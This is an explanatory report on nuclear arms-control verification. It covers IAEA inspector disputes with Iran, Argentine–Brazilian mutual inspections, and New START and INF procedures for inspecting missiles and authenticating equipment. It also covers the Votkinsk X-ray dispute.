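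In September, the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In October, Grossi told the Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November, he told the Board that inspectors had visited only Bushehr during the previous quarter. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors from the bombed sites.

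Iran blames the attacks on its nuclear facilities for the interruption of full safeguards. Its envoy, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further strikes on those facilities. It also promised to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

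The attacks explain why inspections stopped in June 2025 and again in February 2026, since the Agency itself suspended them. They explain Iran's long refusal afterward less well. Iran admitted inspectors to Bushehr from 12 to 15 September 2026, so the threat of attack did not make every inspection impossible. But Bushehr is a power plant that runs on Russian fuel, and inspectors there learn little about the damaged enrichment plants or the missing uranium.

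Iran argued in November that findings from inspections of those sites could reach the United States, which sits on the Board, and help it plan attacks, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Washington had recently offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. The standard agreement obliges the Agency to protect confidential information but lets it give the Board specific details when the Agency's work requires it. A state might therefore trust every inspector and still worry about who will read their reports. UN inspections in Iraq were used for spying, which gives that worry some basis.

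On 7 December 2026 Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear programme, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iran's leader had not authorized talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). The 120 designations that Iran had cited in 2024 did little to protect access, because designation makes a person eligible to inspect but the state must still let them in.

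### Whether the remedies worked

The Agency's first remedy is to propose replacements for the inspectors a state has removed. This worked after 2023 in the narrow sense that Iran accepted 14 new inspectors within five months. But replacements can keep up the number of inspectors without restoring the expertise that the state has removed.

The Board was supposed to deal with the wider pattern. Three days after Grossi's statement, the United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran reverse the withdrawals immediately, but in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint Statement on Iran's De-Designation of Experienced IAEA Inspectors* (2023) they promised only to respond after further reports from Grossi. The prospect of action by the Board did not lead to a quick reversal. Grossi was still condemning the withdrawals in February 2024, and Iran was still defending them in March.

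The wording of paragraph 9, which concerns "repeated refusal" that would impede inspections, may have contributed to this. Iran could answer that it had objected to some inspectors but accepted others, and that 120 people were enough. A state that refused everyone could not make this argument, so the paragraph is much weaker against a few well-chosen refusals than against a blanket one.

Either side can also take a dispute about the agreement to a three-member tribunal, whose decisions are binding. The Agency could have argued that the right to object must be read together with the agreement's duty to cooperate, but the case would have been hard to win because the text allows objections at any time and Grossi had already said that Iran's step was formally permitted.

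The Board also has stronger powers. It can call on a state to take "essential and urgent" action, and it can report to the Security Council that the Agency cannot verify that no material has gone missing. In June 2025 it used the first power on Iran and made the finding needed for the second. Its main complaints were about undeclared nuclear material and Iran's failure to explain it, not about the inspectors Iran had removed two years earlier. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out that neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the safeguards agreements contain the term non-compliance, and that the Board has never agreed on a definition. The Board can therefore adapt to unusual cases, but a state cannot know in advance how many inspectors it could refuse before the Board found it non-compliant.

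Two months after the referral to the Security Council, inspectors had still not regained access. The attacks had given Iran a new reason to refuse, so this case is not a fair test of the Board's powers in peacetime. The 2023 case is a better test because there was no war in Iran and the only question was whether the Board would defend the Agency's choice of inspectors.

A rule like START I's would have helped there, because Iran could not have cited the behaviour of Western governments to justify removing someone it had already accepted. A softer version would let a state remove an inspector for any reason, but the inspector would stay until the state had accepted an equally qualified replacement. Both ideas are inferences from the two sets of rules, and many states would probably resist them.

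### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

The rival states Argentina and Brazil chose to have their nuclear plants inspected by each other's nationals. In July 1991 they founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro, which runs the inspections.

Argentina and Brazil each nominate specialists, most of whom keep their regular jobs in their country's nuclear institutions. A commission with two members from each country draws up the list of inspectors. ABACC's secretariat picks a team from the list for each inspection, and the team answers to ABACC during the mission. The senior post in the secretariat alternates between an Argentine and a Brazilian.

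This makes some kinds of refusal much harder. Neither country can exclude the other's nationals without ending the system, and if one tried, the other could immediately close its own plants to inspectors. Both have enrichment programmes, so each can send inspectors who understand enrichment plants. The IAEA has neither advantage in Iran, which has no inspectors abroad to lose and can remove the Agency's specialists while still admitting its other inspectors.

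Under this arrangement, two neighbours might agree to overlook each other's violations, so other governments would have little reason to accept their word. Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA therefore signed a four-party safeguards agreement in December 1991, which came into force in 1994. The IAEA checks ABACC's findings and takes its own measurements, much as it checks a national accounting system under the standard agreement. Teams from the two agencies usually inspect together and share some equipment, but each agency draws its own conclusions.

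Argentina and Brazil had long competed for influence in South America, and under military rule both built enrichment plants outside IAEA safeguards. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered unfair because it let five states keep nuclear weapons. Mutual inspections let them stay outside the treaty and still show that they were not building bombs. They also hoped for easier access to foreign nuclear technology, which supplier countries were restricting. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

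Relations between Argentina and Brazil had improved well before the inspections began. The two countries settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River in 1979 and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Argentina returned to civilian rule in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. Later in 1985, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy. Sarney visited Argentina's enrichment site at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Alfonsín visited Brazil's at Iperó in 1988. By 1991 the two countries were also forming a common market with Paraguay and Uruguay.

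ABACC is therefore good evidence that rivals can use each other's experts as inspectors for decades, but weaker evidence that enemies would agree to start. Neither country had nuclear weapons to protect or had recently threatened to bomb the other's plants. Both did have industrial secrets. In 2004 Brazil refused to give IAEA inspectors a full view of the centrifuges at its Resende plant, and Brazil and the IAEA had to negotiate a way to check the plant without fully exposing the machines.

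## Who controls each step of an inspection

Brazil and the IAEA were already in dispute when they had to negotiate what inspectors could see at Resende. New START settled most such questions in advance. Its rules fixed who chose each item, who handled it, where the inspectors stood and how many minutes they could look at it.

Each side could carry out 18 inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, meaning missiles loaded in their launchers and bombers ready for service. The other eight were Type Two inspections, mostly at storage depots, repair plants and similar sites. The rules were the same in both countries, so an American visit to a Russian missile base also shows how a Russian visit to an American one worked.

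### From the airport to the base

Washington first notified Moscow that a team was coming and gave a time by which the team would name the site it would inspect. The team landed at one of two Russian airports. Each airport served its own list of sites, so Moscow learned from the team's choice of airport only which list the site was on.

Russian escorts met the inspectors' plane and stayed with the team until it left the country. They examined the team's equipment while the inspectors watched, and could hold back any device they thought could be used for something unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors could not use their own phones or other personal electronics at the site. They had to address all requests to the escorts, not the base's staff, and they called the American embassy on Russian equipment.

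Within four hours of landing, the team leader named the base and the type of inspection in writing. The escorts then had to disclose how many of the base's missiles were there. If fewer than half were present, the leader could go ahead, choose another site served by the same airport, or go home without using up one of the ten visits. The threshold was 30 per cent for submarine missiles and 70 per cent for bombers. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, this ensured that inspectors could see a substantial part of the force at a base.

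Moscow's one broad way to keep a team out was to exempt a facility from inspection temporarily, which a host could do in exceptional circumstances if it explained why through diplomatic channels. The American analysis gives two examples, an air base supporting military operations and a site damaged by a natural disaster. The two governments agreed that exemptions should be rare, but the host decided when it needed one.

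Otherwise, Russia had to restrict activity at the base within an hour of the time set for naming it. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* barred it from removing missiles, mobile launchers, or any closed vehicle or container large enough to hide one. It could not open a closed silo door or start adding or removing warheads. At a submarine base, the submarines had to stay in the waters marked on an agreed chart and out of dry dock. The only exception was for emergency work.

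No inspector was at the base to enforce the freeze. Russia had 24 hours to bring the team there, compared with nine hours under the INF Treaty. According to the American analysis, the negotiators wanted to allow for safe travel and reduce late arrivals caused by weather. In the meantime, the United States had to rely on its satellites, which might show an open silo or a missing submarine but could easily miss a truck. Russia still didn't know which missile the team would choose. If it had put too many warheads on several missiles, it would have had to correct all of them in a day without attracting attention.

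### Declaring first, choosing second

Once the team reached the base, the escorts had an hour to brief it. They gave the leader a diagram of the site and written figures for the missiles and launchers there, including the number of warheads on each deployed missile. The leader chose one missile for a warhead count only after receiving these figures, and did so in writing. The leader could also choose one silo that Russia had declared empty. At an air base, the team could choose up to three bombers.

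This order made a single check much more useful, because Russia had to commit to a warhead count for every missile before it knew which one the Americans would choose to inspect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* describes the purpose as deterring either side from putting more warheads on a missile than it had declared.

Suppose one missile in ten carried an undeclared warhead and the inspectors chose missiles at random. A single count would have a 10 per cent chance of finding a violation, the ten counts allowed each year would have a 65 per cent chance, and 20 counts over two years would have an 88 per cent chance. If only one missile in 300 carried an extra warhead, ten counts would find it about 3 per cent of the time. The real chances were lower because some Type One visits went to bomber bases. The quota could therefore deter large-scale cheating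 but did little against a single extra warhead, which would also have mattered little militarily.

### Counting warheads under covers

On a long-range missile, each warhead sits inside a reentry vehicle, a cone-shaped shell that protects it as it reenters the atmosphere. The reentry vehicles are mounted on the missile's front section, beneath a nose cone called a shroud. Their exact shape can reveal something about the weapon's design, so the host could cover them before inspectors looked.

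The escorts first took the team to the silo, where a satellite receiver confirmed that it was the one the leader had chosen. The escorts decided where the inspectors would stand, normally within 50 metres of the silo and with a clear view of its upper edge. The Russian crew opened the door when it chose. From then on, the inspectors could watch the silo without interruption.

The crew could prepare the missile for viewing in its silo or remove the front section and drive it to a separate building. In the second case, the inspectors followed the vehicle, then searched the building for other front sections or reentry vehicles. The crew could then remove the shroud and put on the covers out of sight, while the inspectors watched every exit or sealed it. Nothing large enough to hold a reentry vehicle could leave until the inspectors had checked it or waived their right to.

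Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look at the covered front section, from no more than five metres away. The escorts chose the spot, but it had to offer a clear view. Afterward, the inspectors could search the room again, including the space under the shroud, in case the crew had removed a warhead and left it there. They could also measure hard covers before the crew put them on, which made it difficult to hide two warheads under one cover.

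The Americans therefore chose which missile to inspect, and only the Russians handled it. If Russia had chosen, it could have presented a missile it knew complied. If the Americans had opened the missile themselves, they could have learned how the warheads were built, and Russia could have blamed them for any damage to a live weapon. The main weakness was that the Russian crew did part of its work unseen. Searching the room before and after, and guarding the exits in between, largely dealt with this, because a reentry vehicle is large and solid, and the crew could not easily have hidden one in the room or carried it out unnoticed.

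The covers did not make the count less reliable either. The inspectors were looking for too many reentry vehicles, so they did not need to know what was inside each one. If Russia had mounted an empty reentry vehicle, it would only have used up part of its own allowance. The escorts sometimes had reason to claim that another object on the front section was not nuclear and should not count, but they had to prove this to the inspectors' satisfaction and could use a neutron detector to do so.

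The team also read the serial number of the chosen missile and of every spare missile at the base. The host applied these numbers with its own technology, could not change them later, and gave the other side a list. A missile kept in a canister had its number on both the first stage and the canister. A number that was missing from the list, or that belonged to a missile at another base, was evidence of an undeclared missile or an unreported move. A count alone might have missed either, since the total could still have been correct.

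The warhead count had no time limit. The team had up to 24 hours for the rest of a missile base, mainly the maintenance facility where Russia kept spare missiles, and could stay another eight hours if the escorts agreed.

Type Two inspections followed a similar sequence, but the inspectors counted mounted weapons only at bomber storage sites. They read serial numbers, counted and measured stored missiles and launchers, and compared the results with the host's declaration, usually within 24 hours. On some visits, they had up to 12 hours to check that the host had destroyed or converted a weapon as it had reported. On others, they checked that the host had not put closed facilities back into use.

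### What inspectors could not open

The INF Treaty kept inspectors out of spaces that could not hold what they were looking for. If a building or container was too small to hold a banned missile, one of its stages or its launcher, inspectors could only look at it from outside and measure it. They also could not enter a large room if the host showed them that the smallest banned item could not be brought into it. During short visits, inspectors could only view the missiles from outside and measure them.

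New START set size thresholds for each country, based on the smallest missile or bomber that it had declared of each kind.

| Type of site | Threshold in Russia | Threshold in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 19.5 m long, 1.95 m in diameter | 7.0 m long, 1.68 m in diameter |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 12.1 m long, 1.80 m in diameter | 7.0 m long, 2.1 m in diameter |
| Heavy bombers | 49 m long, 50 m wide, 13 m high | 20 m long, 41 m wide, 5 m high |

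Inspectors could look inside an object only if each of its dimensions was at least 97 per cent of the threshold. At a Russian base for land-based missiles, they therefore could not look inside an 18-metre container, however wide it was. The American threshold for these missiles was much lower, probably because the United States stored them in separate stages and a first stage counted as an item to look for.

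If a covered object was large enough, the escorts uncovered part of it, and removed the rest of the cover only if the inspectors still could not tell what it was. Inspectors measured a building's doorway first, since a missile too large for the doorway could not be inside. The most disruptive steps had their own quotas. For example, a team leader could ask the host to take a submarine missile out of its loading tube only once a year.

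These rules let inspectors and escorts settle most questions of access with a tape measure. The inspectors did not have to rely on the host's word about what was in a small box, because the host did not have to explain it. However, the inspectors could not look for small items. A spare warhead would fit in a container far below the size threshold, but this did not undermine New START, which limited deployed warheads and not those in storage.

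### Watching a factory gate

A short visit shows only what is at a base on one day. The INF Treaty also had to ensure that the Soviet Union did not secretly resume production of banned missiles. This was a particular concern at Votkinsk, where the plant had assembled three banned types, the SS-20, SS-12 and SS-23. Inspectors at a missile base would have had little chance of catching an SS-20 that left the factory in a canister for the permitted SS-25 and went to a hidden site.

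Monitors at the gate could check every shipment before it entered the Soviet rail network. Their compound covered about a hectare and stood 50 yards from the plant's main exit, next to the railway line and the road. Harahan describes round-the-clock shifts of a duty officer and three inspectors, who worked in pairs and also patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter. Up to 23 of the 30 Americans were to be employees of a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, who would run and maintain the equipment. The site commander, his deputy and the treaty specialists came from the On-Site Inspection Agency. The first Hughes staff arrived in mid-August 1988, about six weeks after monitoring began.

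Work at the gate was divided much as it was at a missile base. Before a shipment large and heavy enough to be a banned missile reached the gate, the Soviet side had to declare what it was. The Americans could weigh and measure any vehicle, and had to let it go if it was too small or too light. If a large vehicle supposedly carried no missile, they could look inside, and the Soviet escorts had to show that any large container in it was harmless. If the Soviet side declared a permitted missile, the Americans could measure its canister. They could also X-ray the canister once their scanner was working, which happened only after a long dispute. Up to eight times a year, they could look inside a canister, with the missile left in place and an escort present throughout.

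At Magna, the Hercules company built a double fence, two miles long and nine feet high, around the 185-acre plant. The plant had made motors for the banned Pershing II missile and was still making other rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. Any vehicle large enough to carry a Pershing II first stage had to leave by a single, specially built road. The Soviet inspectors worked 24-hour shifts at three-day intervals and could also watch the plant's two other exits. They relied on their eyes and simple measuring tools for more than a year, until their monitoring equipment was ready. They had chosen not to install an X-ray scanner, although the treaty gave them the same right to one as the United States.

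Portal monitoring gave the inspecting party nearly complete knowledge of one factory, but it needed a permanent staff and revealed nothing about missiles built elsewhere. After the INF Treaty's second year, both countries would lose their right to monitor if the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling a missile that outwardly resembled a banned one. They would regain that right if assembly resumed.

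New START replaced the monitors at Votkinsk with a requirement that Russia notify the United States 48 hours before a missile left the plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. The George W. Bush administration had agreed to end the monitoring, and Russia later rejected American efforts to restore it. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* attributes the treaty's verification changes partly to a wish to reduce costs and complexity.

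The notice gave the United States time to direct a satellite at the plant, and inspectors could later look for the missile's serial number at the base where Russia said it had gone. This was a reasonable substitute for a monitor at the plant's gate as long as Russia reported every missile. If Russia had sent one out without notice, a monitor would have been much more likely to detect it than a satellite that passed overhead occasionally.

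### When the two sides disagreed

Inspectors who were unsure about something first asked the escorts to explain it. If they still had questions about an object or a building, they could request a photograph, which the escorts had to take. Under the INF Treaty, the inspectors brought an instant camera that produced duplicate prints, but an escort operated it. Under New START, the host also supplied the camera, a commercially available digital model with at least ten megapixels.

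Both sides looked at the camera's screen and agreed on the angle. An escort placed a measuring stick against the object, took the picture and printed it. If the inspectors found the print sharp enough, the escort made two more for the report. Each of these had a description in English and Russian and was signed by the team leader and an escort. This procedure kept the inspectors from photographing anything else at the base. It also gave them evidence that the host could hardly dismiss, since its own officer had taken the picture and signed it.

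If an inspector broke the rules, the escorts raised it with the team leader, who had to prevent it from happening again. The team leader could also complain about an escort who broke the rules. If they could not settle a complaint on the spot, the side that made it could put a statement in the inspection report, and the other side could add a reply. The visit did not have to stop because of a dispute. Even if a satellite receiver gave a position that did not match the silo the team had chosen, the inspectors recorded the problem and carried on.

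The INF Treaty gave teams on short visits four hours to finish their report at the site. At the factories, the inspectors wrote one report a month, which included the number of declared missile shipments, the measurements and any photographs. The host could add its comments. The team leader and an escort signed each report, and each government kept a copy. The escort's signature confirmed what the inspectors had measured and what each side had said about it, but did not commit the host to the inspectors' interpretation.

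Unresolved questions went to a joint commission. The INF Treaty created the Special Verification Commission, START I the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, and New START the Bilateral Consultative Commission. According to Harahan, the Special Verification Commission began meeting in Geneva in June 1988 and spent much of its first 18 months on problems at Votkinsk and Magna. The two governments could settle such practical questions through diplomacy. In a December 1989 memorandum, for example, they reduced the threshold length for checking cargo at Magna from 3.68 metres to 3.25.

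Each commission had only two parties, so neither could outvote the other, and the result of a deadlock depended on which rule applied until they agreed. Under New START, a host that wanted to exclude a standing building from an inspection site had to tell the other side how it would alter the building so that a missile would no longer fit. The two sides also had to agree on the new boundary and on how to inspect the excluded area. Until they did, the old boundary remained, so the inspectors kept their access. When the inspecting party wanted to bring a new kind of instrument, a deadlock favoured the host, because the inspectors could not use it without the commission's agreement.

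Under New START, nobody had the power to decide who was right about a suspected violation. The inspection report recorded what the inspectors had seen and how the host had answered, and included any photographs. The treaty's commission could discuss the case for as long as both governments were willing, and each government then drew its own conclusion about whether the other had complied. Other countries and the public usually could not judge for themselves, because the treaty barred inspectors from disclosing their findings unless both governments consented.

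## Measuring instruments that both sides could examine

Inspectors did much of their work with tape measures, and an escort could easily check a tape's accuracy. A radiation detector or an X-ray machine is harder to check because its important parts are out of sight. A device built by the inspecting party could secretly record information unrelated to the treaty, and one built by the host could give a harmless reading whenever a banned weapon was nearby.

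*Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) considers what inspectors should do if the host supplies the measuring device. The inspectors need to know that its design is sound, that its makers followed the design, that it works as intended, and that no hidden feature lets banned material pass. They can test it on a known radioactive source, read its documents and software, seal it, and take a duplicate home to examine in private. The paper recommends very simple devices, even if that means using an older processor, because the inspectors have to check every unnecessary function too. The cost of checking rises faster than the inspectors' confidence, which never reaches 100 per cent.

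The paper also recommends choosing equipment at random. Suppose a host supplies three detectors, one of them rigged, and the inspectors randomly pick one to use and another to take home and dismantle. They are as likely to dismantle the rigged detector as to use it. If the host has rigged all three, the inspectors are certain to take a rigged one home, although they might still miss a well-hidden flaw.

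### The neutron detectors of START I

Under START I, inspectors used neutron detectors only when the host had to show that an object was not nuclear. The object might be a cruise missile that the host had declared non-nuclear, or equipment mounted beside the warheads on a long-range missile. Nuclear warheads emit neutrons, mostly from plutonium. If the object passed, the inspectors had measured only background radiation and had learned nothing about a warhead.

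The inspecting party supplied the detector unless the two sides agreed otherwise, according to the U.S. State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. An American set contained two detectors, two electronic counters and a small radioactive test source that emitted about 3,000 neutrons a second. Each count lasted 150 seconds.

The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment* required the inspecting party to first give the host one of each main item of equipment, except the test source, to examine or buy. A host that bought the sample could presumably take it apart completely. The host had 30 days to say whether inspectors could use that model. Inspectors could not bring in any more detectors until the host gave permission, so a host could keep the detectors out by not answering.

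Later detectors could differ from the approved sample, so the inspecting party brought its working sets to the airport where its teams would arrive, and the host had five days to examine them. The host's experts could partly dismantle each set, without damaging it, while the inspecting party watched. The inspecting party could then test the detectors to confirm they still worked.

Up to three sets of instruments stayed at the airport in tamper-proof containers that the inspecting party supplied. When a team arrived, it checked the containers and chose either a stored set or an extra one it had brought. The host had a chance to examine every set the team could choose, including the extra one, but could not know in advance which to sabotage.

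The team had up to four hours to test the set it had chosen. If someone had tampered with all the containers, or none of the stored sets worked, the team could use its extra set. Examining that set could delay the inspection by no more than 12 hours. If a set failed even though its container was intact, the inspecting party had to take it home and explain the fault to the host.

To test a detector, the inspectors first counted neutrons twice with the radioactive source at least three metres away. The two counts had to agree within 30 per cent, and a third count was allowed if they did not. The inspectors then placed the source against the detector and counted twice more. After subtracting the background, they calculated the detector's sensitivity, which had to be within 15 per cent of the laboratory value marked on it. This test would expose a detector that the host had damaged but not a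 secret recording function, so the host needed its own chance to look inside.

The team tested the detector again at the inspection site. From then on, an escort took the measurements while the inspectors watched, so the inspectors did not need to touch the host's weapon. The inspectors chose up to four points on a cruise missile, or one point on an object from a missile's front section. They also told the escort where to place the detector, between seven centimetres and two metres from the surface.

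A thick container might have blocked the neutrons, so the escort also tested for shielding. The escort put the radioactive source inside the container and measured its radiation from outside, then measured it again from the same distance with nothing in between. If less than half the radiation came through the wall, the inspectors noted this in their report.

### Deciding when a count was too high

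Some neutrons reach a detector even when no warhead is nearby, mostly because of cosmic rays. The escort therefore took two background counts at least ten metres from the object and averaged them. If the average was B, the limit for the object was B + 4√B, rounded up. The escort then took two counts at each chosen point on the object. If their average was no higher than the limit, the object passed.

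With a background of 100 counts, the square root is 10 and the limit is 140. With a background of 400, the limit is 480. A source that added 60 counts would exceed the first limit, with a total of 160, but not the second, with a total of 460.

The factor of four made false alarms rare. The variance of a count of random events equals its average, so a single background reading has a variance of B, and the average of two readings has a variance of B/2. If the object is harmless, its average also has a variance of B/2. The difference between the two averages then has a variance of B and a standard deviation of √B. A harmless object fails only if the difference is more than four standard deviations, which happens about once in 31,600 measurements in a normal distribution.

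The actual rate is higher, because the inspectors have to estimate B from the same two noisy readings. If these are low, both B and 4√B will be too low. With this included, a harmless object would fail at a given point about once in 8,000 measurements with a background of 100, and about once in 15,000 with a background of 400. These rates follow from the treaty's formula, though the text does not state them. A false alarm led to further inspection for a cruise missile, and inspectors recorded it in their report for an object from a missile's front section. In neither case did it count as a finding of cheating.

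The wide margin also let some real sources pass. A source that added 80 counts would almost always exceed the limit with a background of 100, but only about half the time with a background of 400. This is probably why the escort had to find another place to measure if the background was above 450 counts, where the margin reached about 85 counts.

The escort could choose where to measure the background, which created another weakness. If the background was 400 counts at the chosen spot but only 100 where the object stood, a source could add 380 counts and still pass. The inspectors had some protection, because they had taken their own background counts in a place both sides had agreed on when they tested the detector at the site, and they would have noticed a large difference.

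INF inspectors had already used neutron detectors on missiles with real warheads. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases for the permitted SS-25, and the Americans worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. The SS-25 carried one warhead and the SS-20 three, so the two missiles emitted different patterns of neutrons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* reports that an American team measured both types at two Soviet bases in the summer of 1989, and that the team's escorts confirmed the data.

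Later teams compared their readings with these measurements. If a reading differed by no more than 50 per cent, they accepted the missile as permitted. If it differed by more, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random to be opened, whatever the readings showed, which gave them a direct check on both the missile and the detector. But readings from real warheads can reveal more than how many there are, and later inspection equipment was designed to prevent that.

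### Detectors and satellite receivers under New START

New START kept most of the START I procedure for detectors. It cut the host's time to examine the working sets from five days to eight hours and required escorts to measure the background at least 50 metres from the missile or bomber.

The inspecting party's detector remained the default. The host could use its own only if both governments agreed in the joint commission. In that case, the *Annex on Inspection Activities* reversed the roles. The host had to hand over a sample and documents explaining the physics and design, and the inspecting party had 30 days to decide whether to accept the detector. The inspecting party's experts could partly dismantle the working sets and seal their cases. The host also supplied the radioactive source for the tests, and the inspecting party could use dosimeters to check that the source emitted neutrons.

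The electronic counter could calculate and display the limit automatically. The host could ask for the same calculation by hand, which required only a square root and some arithmetic. A more elaborate formula might have detected weaker sources, but an officer at a missile base could not have checked it as easily.

The host could hold back a device it suspected without first proving its suspicion. The device stayed at the airport until the team took it home, and the governments had to settle the dispute later, in the joint commission or elsewhere. A host could have misused this power to deprive inspectors of a useful device, but most of their equipment was simple and easy to replace.

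Under both START I and New START, the host country supplied the satellite navigation receivers. Inspectors needed them only to confirm that they had reached the right missile silo, and New START barred any other use. With their own receivers, inspectors might have recorded the exact positions of other things on the base.

Under START I, the two sides first had to agree on four test points, which the host proposed, within 20 kilometres of the airport and at least two kilometres apart. At each point, the inspectors took readings with two of their own receivers and the escorts with two of theirs. At least three of the four readings had to agree within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude (12 seconds of latitude is about 370 metres). The two sides then used the average of the matching readings as the point's official position.

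After that, inspectors arriving for an inspection could test the host's receivers. Each receiver had to give the right position at two of the four points, one chosen by an escort and the other by an inspector. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case, which the escorts kept until the team reached the silo. New START used almost the same test. It let the host choose between the American GPS satellites and Russia's GLONASS, and both sides promised not to interfere with the signals.

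A host could still have programmed a receiver to work correctly near the four known points and give false positions elsewhere. The host could then have taken the inspectors to the wrong silo while the receiver showed the coordinates of the right one. But the inspectors also had a diagram of the base's silos and main roads, so the host would have had to deceive them about their route as well.

The parties took similar care with equipment for monitoring factories. Under START I, both sides sealed each shipment, and the team leader and an escort examined the seals together when it arrived, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 7 to the Inspection Protocol*. Inspectors who surveyed a site before monitoring began could bring a fax machine, but neither side could access it without the other. The host could also read each document before the inspectors sent it, to check for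 unrelated images.

### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union tested their measuring equipment on real nuclear explosions. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it was still unratified because the two countries could not agree on how to verify the limit. In 1987, specialists from both countries' nuclear weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. The two governments then agreed to measure one explosion in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, with scientists from both sides taking readings at each site. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes this as the first time that scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together.

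Each side could propose its own techniques. The Americans wanted to demonstrate CORRTEX, which they considered the most accurate method. The White House said it hoped to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988).

The method required a cable buried near the nuclear device. The shock of the explosion crushed the cable, and the instruments measured how quickly. A larger explosion crushes the cable faster, but the speed also depends on the surrounding rock. The scientists therefore needed to know the local geology to calculate the yield accurately, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies It Violates the INF Treaty. OK, Show It* (2018) explains.

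This made the measurement far more intrusive than recording seismic waves from another country. The host had to let its rival's scientists bring in heavy equipment and work close to a nuclear device that was about to explode. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* reports that the US Air Force loaded 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Semipalatinsk in July 1988. One container of recording instruments weighed 11 tons.

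The Nevada test took place on 17 August, and the Semipalatinsk test followed in September. Both succeeded, and the results helped American and Soviet experts agree on additional verification measures. The United States ratified the treaty on 8 December 1990, and it came into force three days later.

The experiment let each government compare its rival's instruments with its own on the same explosion. The host also knew what kind of device it had built and roughly how large the explosion should be, so it would have had good reason to reject the visitors' equipment if its measurement had been badly wrong. Studying documents or dismantling a cable could not have provided this evidence.

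But neither side had much reason to cheat in these two tests, which both governments had announced and wanted to succeed. The tests were therefore good evidence that the instruments were accurate when the host cooperated, but weaker evidence that they would work if a host tried to hide an explosion above the limit. The two governments also needed more than two years after the first test to finish the verification rules and bring the treaty into force.

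Some participants thought meeting each other mattered more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist, recalled that the two sides built trust by working step by step. These contacts probably made the later talks easier, although the treaty still needed an agreed method of measurement.

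### The X-ray dispute at Votkinsk

The two governments agreed in principle to use CargoScan, an X-ray scanner the Americans had brought to the Votkinsk missile factory, but disagreed about whether it was ready. The scanner could tell an SS-20 from an SS-25 by measuring the missile's second stage inside its closed canister.

Soviet engineers laid the foundation for the scanner's building, a rail spur and a shielding wall. In December 1989 the two governments signed a memorandum that included rules for installing and using CargoScan. Harahan reports that the Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested the system and declared it ready.

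The Soviet side did not agree. In late February its officials raised questions about X-ray safety, joint operating procedures and the storage of magnetic tapes. Justin Lifflander, an American inspector at the site, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that Soviet officials worried the X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel or reveal details of its design. The tapes probably concerned them because American experts could have studied the stored images to learn much more than the length of one stage.

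The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered the Soviet questions one by one. He argued that the treaty and the memorandum already authorized the scanner and its procedures. In Washington, opponents such as Senator Jesse Helms added political pressure by citing the delay as evidence that nobody could verify the treaty.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory. The American inspectors measured it and asked to scan it, but the Soviet officials refused. Both sides agreed to move the railcar into an inspection building in the American compound while their governments discussed what to do. The inspectors kept it under constant watch.

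The missile stayed there for more than a week. The factory faced fines for late delivery, and Lifflander recalled that the Soviet side asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay the $27,000 the factory already owed. Relations at the site remained friendly, and the Soviet guards put their rifles on the floor and tossed a foam football around with the Americans.

On the evening of 9 March, the Soviet officials said the railcar would leave without a scan. Peterson declared that they had denied the United States its treaty rights, ordered photographs of the missile, and asked the officials to open its canister. They did, and the inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, which indicated an SS-25. Two more missiles left the factory that day after manual inspections but without scans.

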